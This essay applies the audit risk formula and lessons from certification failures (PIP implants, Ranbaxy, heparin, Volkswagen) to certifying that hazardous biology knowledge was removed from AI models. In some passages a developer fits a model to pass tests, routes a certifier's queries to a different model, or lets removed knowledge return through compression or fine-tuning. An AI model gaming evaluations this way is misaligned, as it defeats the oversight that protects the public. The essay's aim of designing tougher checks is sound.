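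The audit risk model combines three probabilities:

AR = IR × CR × DR

- Inherent risk (IR) is the probability that a serious error would arise if the company had no controls. It is higher if the wholesaler makes many of its sales in the last days of December.
- Control risk (CR) is the probability that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct such an error in time. If the software and the supervisor would stop half of serious errors, control risk is 50%.
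- Detection risk (DR) is the probability that the auditor's direct tests miss a serious error that is present. Her letters might happen to reach only customers whose balances are right.
- Audit risk (AR) is the probability that the accounts contain a serious error and the auditor misses it.

Inherent risk and control risk depend on the company, as the American standards printed in the Federal Register (2010) explain, so the auditor can only assess them. She can change detection risk by testing more, or with better tests. She therefore decides how much audit risk to accept, assesses the first two factors, and solves for the third:

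DR = AR / (IR × CR)

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. An appendix to its sampling standard, *AS 2315* (the international equivalent is ISA 530), works through cases with an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 100%. If the auditor does not rely on the controls and has no other direct evidence, her sample can have at most a 5% chance of missing a serious error. This limit rises to 10% if control risk is 50%, and to 50% if control risk is 10%. If control risk is 10% and the auditor also compares the year's sales with other figures, a check that would catch half of the remaining serious errors, the formula calls for no sampling.

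### Testing the controls

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, an auditor who wants to rely on a control must show that it is well designed and that it worked throughout the period she relies on it. At the wholesaler, she could ask the staff how billing works, watch them do it, inspect the shipping notes, and repeat the check herself by matching invoices to shipments. The PCAOB lists these four methods from weakest to strongest, and doesn't accept the staff's answers alone as enough evidence. The more she plans to rely on a control, the more persuasive her evidence must be.

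If a control leaves a record for each transaction, an auditor can test a sample. Suppose she can tolerate a 5% failure rate on invoices. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who checks 60 items and finds no failures may conclude that the true failure rate is acceptably unlikely to exceed 5%. If the control failed on exactly 5% of invoices, the chance of drawing 60 without a failure would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Two failures in the sample would probably be too many.

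No formula converts that failure rate into a control risk, so the auditor must use judgement. An invoice that nobody approved may still be correct, so the PCAOB expects errors in the accounts to be rarer than failures of the control. If the necessary controls are missing or ineffective, or if the auditor has too little evidence about them, she must set control risk at the maximum.

Accurate accounts don't prove that the controls work, because the staff may have made no serious mistakes that year. The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly and not infer its effectiveness from a lack of errors. By the same rule, a certifier couldn't conclude that a filter worked just because the pathogen model did badly on a biology test, since the model might be too small to have learned the subject even without the filter.

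### The pathogen model with illustrative numbers

For knowledge removal, inherent risk could be the chance that a model would hold the dangerous knowledge if the developer did nothing to remove it. Control risk would be the chance that the removal pipeline fails to remove it, and detection risk would be the chance that the certifier's outcome checks pass a model that still has it.

The figures here are invented. Suppose the regulator tolerates an overall risk of 0.02 and inherent risk is 0.8. If the pipeline's controls earn a control risk of 0.25, the permitted detection risk is

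0.02 / (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.10

If they earn no credit, it is

0.02 / (0.8 × 1) = 0.025

| Control risk | Share of bad models that the checks may miss | Sensitivity the checks need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 5% | 95% |
| 1.00 | 2.5% | 97.5% |

A certifier who gives credit for good controls can therefore accept checks that miss four times as many bad models. The certifier would next have to convert the permitted detection risk into a number of checks, but more checks help only if they can reveal knowledge that remains in the model.

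The PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk, which comes from examining only some items, from nonsampling risk, which remains even if the auditor examines every item. For example, letters to the customers listed in the wholesaler's books can't reveal a debt that nobody recorded. The appendix with the formula assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible. For AI models, nonsampling risk may be the larger of the two, because a multiple-choice test can miss suppressed knowledge no matter how many questions it includes. A certifier who writes 0.10 into the formula needs evidence that her checks catch 90% of bad models, and such evidence is scarce for hazardous knowledge.

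The formula also doesn't keep the share of wrong certificates constant. Take 1,000 models, and assume that the checks pass 95% of clean ones:

| | Control risk 0.25 | Control risk 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with residual knowledge | 200 | 800 |
| Of these, models that pass | 20 | 20 |
| Clean models that pass | 760 | 190 |
| Share of passing models with residual knowledge | 2.6% | 9.5% |

In both cases 20 of the 1,000 models hold the knowledge and pass, which is the tolerated risk of 0.02. But a buyer who sees only the certified models faces a risk of 9.5% in the second case, almost four times the 2.6% in the first. To bring the second case down to 2.6%, the checks could miss only about 0.6% of bad models. The second column is a worst case, since a pipeline that earns no credit may still work. Even so, a regulator who cares how reliable each certificate is should use Bayes' rule, as in the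 earlier example, not just the audit formula.

### Evidence for a control risk of 0.25

To justify a control risk of 0.25, the developer has to show that its pipeline succeeds in at least three out of four cases where a model would otherwise have learned the subject.

The auditor would begin with the filter's design. She could add known virology papers to the filter's input, as the previous section suggested, and sample the documents that the filter let through. The list of dropped documents wouldn't reveal gaps, because it contains only what the filter caught. The PCAOB similarly warns that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded purchases, an auditor might instead examine the company's payments after year-end.

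She would then check that the developer used the filter as documented. Since filtering takes so little computing, she could rerun it, which is the strongest of the four methods. Her evidence must cover the whole training run, including data added late. American auditors face a similar issue when they give an opinion on a company's controls as well as its accounts. That opinion describes the controls at a single date, but to rely on the controls, auditors need evidence for the whole period. Likewise, a developer's pipeline could be in order on the day of the audit but have lacked its main filter when the model was trained.

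Even if a control is well designed and operates correctly, that doesn't establish a control risk of 0.25. In accounting, a control can fail on one invoice without making the total seriously wrong. But a model could learn most of a subject from a few papers that a filter missed, so a filter that misses 1% of papers might fail on far more than 1% of models.

The auditor therefore also needs results from earlier models. If the pipeline failed a quarter of the time, the chance of 11 successes in a row would be 0.75^11, or about 4%, so 11 clean models would support a control risk below 0.25 with 95% confidence. This assumes that each model would have learned the subject without the filter, that the tests on it missed nothing, and that the new model resembles the earlier ones. The runs must also differ enough to count as separate evidence. Eleven runs on the same data with the same filter would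 share any gap in the filter's list of terms, so together they might provide little more evidence than one run.

The eleven would probably be small models because of the cost. A certifier with results only from small models could give partial credit, such as a control risk of 0.5, or no credit. Financial auditors have the same freedom, because the PCAOB doesn't require them to rely on controls.

### The minimum of direct testing

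However well the controls work, the PCAOB expects auditors to perform some direct tests of each relevant assertion for every significant account. A relevant assertion is a specific claim about the account, such as that the wholesaler's customers exist or that they owe the stated amounts. For significant risks, which include every risk of fraud, the tests should cover individual items as well as overall comparisons. Because managers can override controls and staff can make mistakes, auditors should still do some direct testing when the formula calls for no sampling.

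Paragraph 18 of ISA 330, the international standard on responding to risks, similarly requires auditors to test directly each material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, whatever the assessed risk. "Material" means large or important enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts.

The PCAOB also requires auditors to test controls when direct tests of the figures can't provide enough evidence, which may happen when a company creates and processes important records only electronically. Direct tests are even more clearly insufficient for a claim about what was absent from a model's training data, because Thudi and colleagues argue that it can't be settled from the finished parameters.

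Auditors also can't rely on old tests of a control indefinitely. The PCAOB requires evidence from the current year about every control they rely on, though earlier results can affect how much they need. ISA 330 is more lenient. According to the text reproduced on TaxGuru, an Indian tax site, auditors must retest a control if a relevant change has occurred, and otherwise at least once in every third audit. They must also test some controls in each audit, rather than testing them all in one year and none in the next two. A three-year interval looks too long for AI, because a developer may change its pipeline several times in that period.

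The PCAOB asks auditors to make their work partly unpredictable. They might arrive unannounced, visit a different warehouse each year, or examine balances that would normally be too small to test. A comparable minimum for spot-checks of knowledge removal would have the certifier test every released model on each major hazardous subject and vary the questions unpredictably, even if the process audit found nothing wrong.

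### The proposed revision of ISA 330

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, now proposes to remove the minimum in paragraph 18. The consultation runs from 5 August to 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. The IAASB targets late 2027 for the final standard in its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). The standard would take effect about 18 months after approval, so the present rule should last until at least spring 2029.

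The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter, summarises the changes. Auditors would no longer have to test a material item directly if they had identified no risk of a serious error in it. Where they had identified a risk, tests of controls alone could be enough under three conditions:

- the inherent risk is not at the higher end of the range;
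- the risk does not count as significant;
- the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level.

The IAASB's reason is that a recent revision of another standard, ISA 315, made risk assessment more rigorous, so auditors can rely on that assessment to decide where direct tests are necessary. In exchange, auditors would have to judge at the end whether their evidence was sufficient, and document more of their reasoning. In *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, expects more focused audits but lists the extra documentation among the costs. The PCAOB's separate minimum would not change.

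The argument for the proposal depends on auditors recognising risky items before they test them. Paragraph 18 protects against the risks they overlook. That protection would matter more in knowledge removal, where nobody has decades of experience of seeing which models turn out to be bad. Even under the proposed rule, a pathogen model would be unlikely to qualify for an exemption, because a capable model trained on unfiltered biology has a high inherent risk. A certifier could more plausibly apply the exemption to minor hazards.

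### Criticisms of the model

One criticism is that the formula multiplies factors that aren't independent. Managers under pressure to inflate sales may also override the controls and mislead the auditor, which raises all three risks together. The PCAOB, however, calls the factors independent in its appendix.

Multiplying the risks is defensible because the same appendix defines the risk of each direct test as the chance that it misses errors the controls have already missed. The product then follows from the rules of probability, even if the factors are related. The difficulty is estimating that chance, as in the earlier case of a filter and a test that share a list of topics. If the certifier's checks miss 10% of untreated models but 40% of those that slip through this developer's filter, the overall risk is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.08, four times what the regulator tolerates.

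Auditors can reduce the confusion between the first two factors by assessing them separately. ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021), Singapore's version of ISA 315, requires separate assessments of inherent and control risk. A certifier who did this would have to say how dangerous the model would have been without the filter before considering how much the filter reduced that danger.

Another criticism is that the numbers are judgements presented as measurements. If the certifier sets control risk at 0.25 and the true figure is 0.5, the overall risk doubles to 0.04, and the calculation won't reveal the mistake. A certifier with a fixed budget could also choose whatever control risk makes her planned tests sufficient. The PCAOB concedes that the model isn't meant as a formula containing every relevant factor, and says only that some auditors find it useful for planning. Defenders of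 the model can reply that auditors make the judgement whether or not they write down a number, and that a written number is easier to challenge. That reply is sound if the certificate includes the numbers and the evidence for them.

After several years without problems, an auditor may also come to rely on controls out of habit, repeating last year's tests without asking whether the controls still suit the business. The rules on retesting and unpredictability are partly meant to prevent this. But IPA's *IFAC submission ED 315*, from an Australian professional accounting body, says that auditors lean towards direct testing and rely too little on controls, and so understand less about how transactions reach the accounts. A tester who never read the developer's records would have the same weakness, and might not know, for example, that a separate team had added data outside the normal pipeline.

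### Inspections of auditors

The PCAOB reviews a selection of completed audits and publishes how many were seriously deficient. As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) explains, audits in Part I.A of its reports are those in which the firm hadn't obtained enough appropriate evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the company's controls, or both. For the four largest firms, Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives the rates up to 2024, and Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, report the latest:

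| Inspection year | Big Four audits with Part I.A deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In 2025, Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. Other auditors did worse, and the PCAOB put the rate for all inspected firms at 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025.

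The CLS Blue Sky Blog article questions the sudden improvement among the largest firms, since one might expect progress to slow as the rate approached zero. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, describes meaningful progress but warns that inspection findings don't comprehensively assess a firm. The rates alone can't show whether audits improved or inspections became less demanding.

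Inspection results are also weak evidence about control reliance. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 3 of 64 EY audits, down from 18 of 64 the year before. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* attributes the three to the testing of controls, direct testing, or both, so the rate doesn't measure how often auditors trusted controls too much. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But problems with auditing controls go back at least to 2013, when the PCAOB issued an alert about requirements for auditing internal controls that inspectors often cited in their reports (Center for Audit Quality, 2019).

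The rates do show that trained auditors, working under detailed standards and expecting inspection, sometimes sign opinions without enough evidence. Certifiers of knowledge removal would have newer methods and less experience. A regulator should have a sample of their work inspected, including the evidence behind each control risk assessment, before it lets them test models less because they trust a pipeline.

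### A serious error without a money threshold

An auditor can express a serious error as a sum of money. She sets a tolerable misstatement, the largest error an account can contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. In one of the PCAOB's examples, it is $50,000 for a balance of $1 million. Because errors are measured in money, she can also add several small ones together and compare the total with a limit.

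Hazardous knowledge has no agreed threshold and no common unit. An attacker who lacks only the last step of a ten-step dangerous procedure might get everything they need from a model that knows just that step, and nothing useful from a model that knows the other nine. The regulator therefore has to define what counts as a bad model before anyone can estimate detection risk. The same check might miss 2% of models that know the whole procedure but 60% of those that know one crucial step.

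The tolerated risk also needs justification. The PCAOB warns that risk levels used for sampling in other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit combines many related tests. The same warning applies to a certifier who borrows the 5% from the PCAOB's appendix. A wholesaler's bank might accept a 2% chance that the auditor missed a $50,000 error, but a 2% chance of missing knowledge that might help someone start a pandemic could be far too high, and the formula has no term for the size of the harm.

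## Certificates that trusted documents while the product was defective

A certifier who sets control risk at 0.25 because a developer's records look good is assuming that the records are true. If they are false, she has cut back her own tests where she most needed them. Certifiers in other industries have made this mistake. One approved a French maker of breast implants for more than twelve years, and for most of that time the company filled implants with a gel that was not in its certified design.

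### The PIP breast implants

European law at the time required companies to get a certificate from a notified body before selling breast implants. A notified body is a firm, usually private, that a member state has declared competent to check a type of product. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, it must inspect the manufacturer's quality system (the procedures for buying materials, making the product and checking it), examine the design dossier, and return periodically to see whether the manufacturer still follows the system. The manufacturer chooses the notified body, and Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which Jean-Claude Mas founded in 1991, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland.

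According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. It also certified the design of PIP's silicone implants in 2004 and in May 2009, ten months before the company collapsed.

The design dossier named a medical gel from Nusil, an American supplier. PIP secretly filled implants with a much cheaper industrial gel instead. The criminal investigation found that PIP had done so since October 2002, while Verbruggen and van Leeuwen date the decision to around 2000. They add that PIP mixed the two gels at random across its production, so a woman could only find out which gel she had by having the implant removed.

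TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. *Appeal court clears inspectors in French breast implants case* (Rosnoblet and Frost, 2015) reports that PIP's employees removed the evidence of the cheaper gel before each annual inspection. The company also deleted its purchases of that gel from its computerised records. The auditors saw manufacturing instructions and production records that described the approved gel, but they never examined an implant.

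About 300,000 women received the counterfeit gel. About a quarter of the implants that surgeons later removed had ruptured. Surgeons did not pick those implants at random, so the rupture rate among all PIP implants may have been lower.

### The compliant samples of 2001

The French health products agency (AFSSAPS) had tested PIP's implants itself. Its chronology, *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company*, describes an inspection in June 2001, soon after PIP began selling the silicone implants in France. The inspectors noted many discrepancies, but the agency considered PIP's answers satisfactory, and samples of the product passed its tests. For both reasons, the agency scheduled no further inspections in the following years and left routine checks to TÜV.

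If the fraud began in October 2002, the samples were probably accurate but became irrelevant when PIP changed its gel. If it began around 2000, the agency may have tested implants that happened to contain the approved gel. Either way, one good result in 2001 could not justify years without another inspection. A regulator who tests the pathogen model once and then trusts the developer's paperwork for its successors would repeat this mistake.

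From 2002 to 2008 the agency relied on reports of problems from surgeons and from PIP itself. TÜV did not forward its annual reports. Surgeons and other health professionals reported 6 ruptures in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 29 in 2009. The agency analysed the 2008 figures only in mid-2009, once it had PIP's sales figures. Until 2009, PIP's rupture rate looked similar to other manufacturers' rates.

That comparison was misleading because many surgeons had not reported ruptures. In less than two years after the agency suspended sales, it received 11 times as many incident reports as in the previous nine years. Many of them concerned ruptures from 2008 or 2009. One surgeon had written repeatedly without getting a reply.

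The rising reports, the surgeon's warnings and a tip-off led the agency to summon PIP at the end of 2009. Some of the company's answers were inconsistent, so the agency ordered an inspection in March 2010. *The great French breast implant scandal*, by Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, reports that the inspectors noticed six discarded containers of Silopren, a silicone made for industrial use, outside the factory. The agency suspended sales on 29 March. It then had laboratories analyse implants taken from the factory, as AFSSAPS's *Implants mammaires pré remplis de gel de silicone* explains, and concluded that the vast majority of the gel PIP had used did not comply.

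### Twenty thousand implants and no gel

PIP hid its purchases of industrial gel, but the French courts found that it had not falsified its records of Nusil gel. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, writing before the 2023 judgment, say that it falsified invoices to make the amounts look right. In 2004 the company bought no Nusil gel but made about 20,000 silicone implants.

An auditor could have found this by comparing how much Nusil gel PIP bought with how many implants it made. If an implant holds roughly 300 grams of gel, 20,000 implants need about six tonnes. TÜV objected in court that this comparison was difficult because an auditor would have to separate one gel from PIP's many other materials and the silicone implants from its other products, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. Those complications matter when the discrepancy is small, but six tonnes of gel is hard to overlook in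 a warehouse, and the auditors could also have asked Nusil how much it had delivered.

Testing implants would also have been affordable. If half of them contained the wrong gel, a random sample of five would have included at least one defective implant 97% of the time. TÜV would have had to take the sample from clinics or unsorted stock, since a company that hides containers before a visit can also choose which implants to hand over.

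The French courts concluded that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, because the staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. AFSSAPS saw no obvious reason to think so, given how elaborate the fraud was. The courts' view seems better supported. PIP left industrial containers against an outside wall even after the agency had summoned it for questioning, which suggests that the concealment depended on careful preparation. AFSSAPS itself later recommended more unannounced inspections, each comparing raw materials with finished products.

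### What the courts expected of TÜV

PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so many women sued its certifier. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in Germany that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what European law required. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The judgment left the conditions under which patients could claim damages to national law.

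French courts then disagreed about whether TÜV had had such evidence:

| Date | Court | Finding on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015, before the EU ruling | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Not at fault |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | At fault |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | At fault from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirmed the fault found at Aix-en-Provence in 2021, but not the period of liability |

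A French court reasoned in 2015 that TÜV did not have to sample or test implants on the market, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. The law firm Jones Day's summary, *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*, explains that TÜV had said it checked the raw-material records of the implant maker PIP, but had missed the mismatch between the gel PIP bought and the implants it sold.

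The same court reached the opposite result six years later (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The judges held that TÜV should have compared the amount of gel with the number of implants, and that the discrepancy would have called for unannounced checks. Judges in Paris limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010 (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Prothèses mammaires PIP*).

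TÜV has always maintained that PIP deceived it. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) points out that the criminal courts recognised the company as a victim of the fraud, and that the Versailles judges thought it had responded appropriately to the information it had. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that the regulations made it responsible for checking PIP's procedures but not for testing finished implants.

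That is a largely accurate description of the European rules, and it exposes a weakness in them. A certifier whose duty begins only when she has evidence has little reason to look for any. TÜV lost in 2023 partly because its auditors had inspected the purchasing department, where they could have seen that orders were missing. An auditor who had inspected less might have had a better defence. A scheme for certifying knowledge removal could avoid this weakness by requiring auditors to compare materials at every audit, whether or not anyone suspects fraud.

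The Cour de cassation sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Lyon. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further rulings from 2024 that the certifier could be liable. In January 2026, almost 16 years after the inspection, the commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay final compensation to 371 women, the news agency EFE reported. Their lawyer put the amounts at €6,000 to €47,000 each. Given that delay, a certifier's liability can compensate victims but does little to stop a product that is already on sale.

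### Ranbaxy and the invented dates

The auditors at PIP could have used honest records to discover the fraud, but at Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, some records of stability tests were false. In these tests, a company stores samples of a drug and tests them at intervals, for example after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013 and admitted that the company had tested some samples weeks or months after the dates it reported to the FDA. The company had also done some tests due months apart on the same day or within a few days of each other, and had kept samples in a refrigerator, where drugs usually degrade more slowly. It agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties.

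Testing the drugs on sale would not easily have exposed this. When the FDA stopped imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs in 2008, it said it had no evidence that the company had shipped defective products. A tablet can have the right strength today and lose it before its expiry date, so a tester has to store it and wait to find out. A certifier who states how well a filtered model's knowledge removal withstands retraining has a similar problem, because testing the model's current answers doesn't show that.

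An inspector could check a few dozen results in a day by comparing the reported dates with the ones that laboratory instruments store automatically, and could count the samples in the storage chambers at the same time. The FDA began to look closely after a former employee, Dinesh Thakur, wrote to it in 2005. He had helped with an internal investigation of the company's data and knew which data were invented.

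A developer's training logs carry dates too, but its engineers can usually edit them. A certifier could require the developer to file a digital fingerprint of its data and each checkpoint with an outside party on the day it creates them. The developer could still file fingerprints of false records, but it could no longer make up those records after learning what the auditor wanted to see.

### Heparin and a test that could not see the contaminant

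In early 2008, American patients began having severe allergic reactions to heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheaper substance made by chemically altering a material found in animal cartilage. American officials linked the contaminated heparin to as many as 81 deaths, though they could not show that it had caused each one.

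The standard test for heparin measured how strongly a sample prevented clotting. The contaminant also prevents clotting, so contaminated heparin could pass even when laboratories ran the test correctly. Testing more batches the same way would have produced more passes. Financial auditors would call this nonsampling risk.

Scientists identified the substance with nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows the structure of the molecules in a sample. The equipment costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but large drug companies already had it, and each sample takes only minutes. The FDA published screening methods in March 2008, within weeks of the first recalls. So the check was affordable before anyone died, but nobody had thought it necessary. There had been a warning in 2007, when suppliers added nitrogen-rich melamine to pet-food ingredients because the usual protein test measured nitrogen.

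The FDA had also never inspected the Chinese plant that made the active ingredient for the American product, because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name. An inspection might have shown how little the plant's staff knew about the workshops that supplied it, but it might still have missed the contaminant, which could have entered earlier in the supply chain.

Multiple-choice tests can miss suppressed knowledge in an AI model in the same way, so the tester needs to measure a different property, such as how quickly the model relearns it.

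### Volkswagen and a product that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars met American pollution limits when regulators tested them in a laboratory. The engine software recognised the standard test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and the duration of the drive, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

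In the Volkswagen case, regulators tested the product itself, but the check failed because Volkswagen knew the test in advance, down to the speed at each second. The case is therefore evidence against relying on outcome checks alone.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on the road. On some routes, one Volkswagen model exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The study reportedly cost about $50,000. California's regulator retested Volkswagens after the company claimed to have fixed them, and kept varying the tests until Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software.

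The researchers compared the same cars in two settings, without needing to read the software. A tester of the pathogen model could do likewise. She might ask for the same information in a multiple-choice question and in the middle of a long, ordinary-looking conversation. If the model answers correctly only in the conversation, either the developer has fitted it to the test or the removal was superficial. The model should fail certification in either case.

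### Allegations against Delve

A more recent dispute concerns computer security certificates. Companies show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses their controls for protecting data, or a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The start-up Delve sells software that automates collecting evidence for both.

In March 2026, an anonymous author accused the company Delve of faking evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without scrutiny, and skipping major requirements while telling clients that they complied fully (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats these claims as allegations rather than findings. It warns that if certificates prove flawed, the legal risk may fall on the companies that relied on them.

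If the accusations are true, this kind of failure differs from the other four because the auditor did hardly any auditing, whereas PIP deceived its auditor. A customer could check easily by asking the auditor which systems it examined and when, or by comparing reports on several companies for identical findings. A regulator could repeat a few audits from the beginning. Buyers of a certified AI model would also want to know who wrote the certifier's conclusions.

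### Five ways for a certificate to fail

| Case | How the defect escaped | Check that could have caught it | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | Staff hid the real material before announced visits | Comparing gel bought with implants made; testing implants from clinics | Yes |
| Ranbaxy | The company reported false test dates | Comparing reported dates with instrument data | Yes |
| Heparin | The standard test responded to the contaminant as if it were the drug | A test of molecular structure | Yes, but few knew it was needed |
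| Volkswagen | The product recognised the test | Measuring emissions on the road | Yes, at about $50,000 |
| Delve (alleged) | Auditors approved conclusions that others had written | Repeating a sample of audits | Probably |

The last column looks more encouraging than it should, because each check takes little work once somebody knows where the defect is. A certifier who doesn't know has to check for many possible defects, most of which are not there.

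These cases also don't show how often certification fails. They are famous because the certificates were wrong, and courts don't write judgments about implant makers whose gel matches their dossiers. PIP was not unique, though. *A non-manufacturer-sponsored, retrospective study to assess 2-year safety outcomes* describes a South Korean company, HansBiomed, that illegally used unapproved materials in its breast implants from 2009. Other failures presumably remain undiscovered. Estimating the failure rate would require re-examining certified products chosen at random.

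### Lessons for knowledge removal

A certifier can still learn from these cases which methods a dishonest or careless developer might use, and choose checks that make those methods harder to use.

The auditor should choose her own samples. If the developer publishes the weights, she can download them from the same site as everyone else. If the developer keeps them private, she can buy access as an ordinary customer and compare the model's answers with those she gets through the account the developer gives her. This is like collecting implants from clinics rather than from the manufacturer.

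Unannounced audits help for the same reason, and European law now requires them for device makers. They may protect a certifier of AI models less than they would have protected PIP's auditors. PIP's staff needed notice to move containers, but a developer that recognises the certifier's account can instantly send her questions to a different model. Anonymous access to the model therefore matters more than surprise visits to an office. For a process audit, the certifier could ask without notice for the checkpoint currently in use and the logs of any training under way.

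Tracing materials is harder to copy. An auditor can do a rough version of the gel calculation, because training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The models of O'Brien and colleagues, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, should each have needed about

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 operations

She could compare that figure with the bills from the company that rented out the processors. Bills for much more computing would suggest training that the developer had not disclosed, although failed runs and experiments also use computing.

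But hazardous text makes up a far smaller share of a training run than gel does of an implant. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the removed knowledge, they used 305 million tokens of biology papers, about 0.06% of a training run of 550 billion tokens. No computing invoice would reveal an addition that small. The auditor would have to ask each data supplier what it delivered and match the fingerprints of those files with the files that entered the filter. Text that the developer itself collected from the internet has no supplier, so she would have to depend on download logs and interviews with the people who ran the collection.

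Varying the tests guards against both the Volkswagen and the heparin failures, but each requires a different kind of variation. New wordings and settings make a test harder to recognise. They don't help if every version measures only the answers the model gives, so the certifier also needs relearning tests or measurements inside the model.

None of the four established frauds came to light through a routine certification audit. Surgeons, patients, a former employee and university researchers supplied the first evidence, and AFSSAPS took years to act on some of it. A certifier of knowledge removal should therefore give the developer's staff a confidential way to report problems, and respond to their reports. She can't count on warnings from the public, because someone who gets dangerous information from the pathogen model has every reason to keep quiet, whereas a patient with a ruptured implant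 eventually sees a surgeon.

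## How many models to check, and how often

A certifier who can't rely on the public to report failed removals has to look for them herself, and she can't test everything. Factory inspectors use a formula to decide how many items to examine, but it requires a population of items to count, and it isn't obvious what to count with AI models.

### What counts as one item

Suppose the developer of the pathogen model trains it in three sizes, saves a few hundred checkpoints, publishes compressed versions, and lets business customers fine-tune it on their own documents. The certifier could count three models or several thousand. Her choice matters because a random sample supports conclusions only about the population she drew it from.

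The broadest unit to check is the model family, all the models trained on the same filtered data. If the filter has a gap, every member of the family probably has it too. The narrowest unit is the checkpoint. Two checkpoints saved an hour apart have almost the same parameters, so testing both adds little to testing one. Checkpoints are more useful for finding out when a model learned something. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models in a main phase and a shorter final phase, and a test at the end of each would show during which phase a model had learned hazardous biology.

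Derived versions need their own tests because knowledge removed from the parent model can return in them. Compression alone brought back some of the text that Fan and colleagues had removed from one model, and further training on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking.

Within a single model, the certifier can sample individual questions or topics, such as viruses or laboratory techniques. A hundred questions about one virus still cover only one topic.

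### The number of clean results

Let p be the share of bad models in the population and s the sensitivity of the check. A check on a randomly chosen model exposes residual knowledge only if the model is bad and the check catches it, which has a probability of ps. If the results are independent, the chance that n checks all come back clean is

(1 − ps)^n

The certifier chooses β, the chance she will accept of missing every bad model. Setting the expression above to at most β and taking logarithms gives

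n ≥ ln(β) / ln(1 − ps)

With p = 0.10 and β = 0.05, a perfect check needs 29 clean results, just as with the drug vials, and a check with a sensitivity of 0.5 needs 59. Other values, all for β = 0.05, are:

| Share of bad models | Sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 23 | 59 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 149 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |

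When ps is small, the number of checks needed is about 3/(ps), so halving the sensitivity roughly doubles the number of checks. The certifier also has to know the sensitivity. If she assumes it is 0.5 and it is actually 0.2, her 59 checks have a 30% chance of missing every bad model, not 5%.

If 10% or more of the models were bad, a perfect check of a random sample of 29 would probably have found one, so a clean sample is evidence that the failure rate is below 10%. The untested models could still include several bad ones, and for pathogens a failure rate just under 10% would be alarming.

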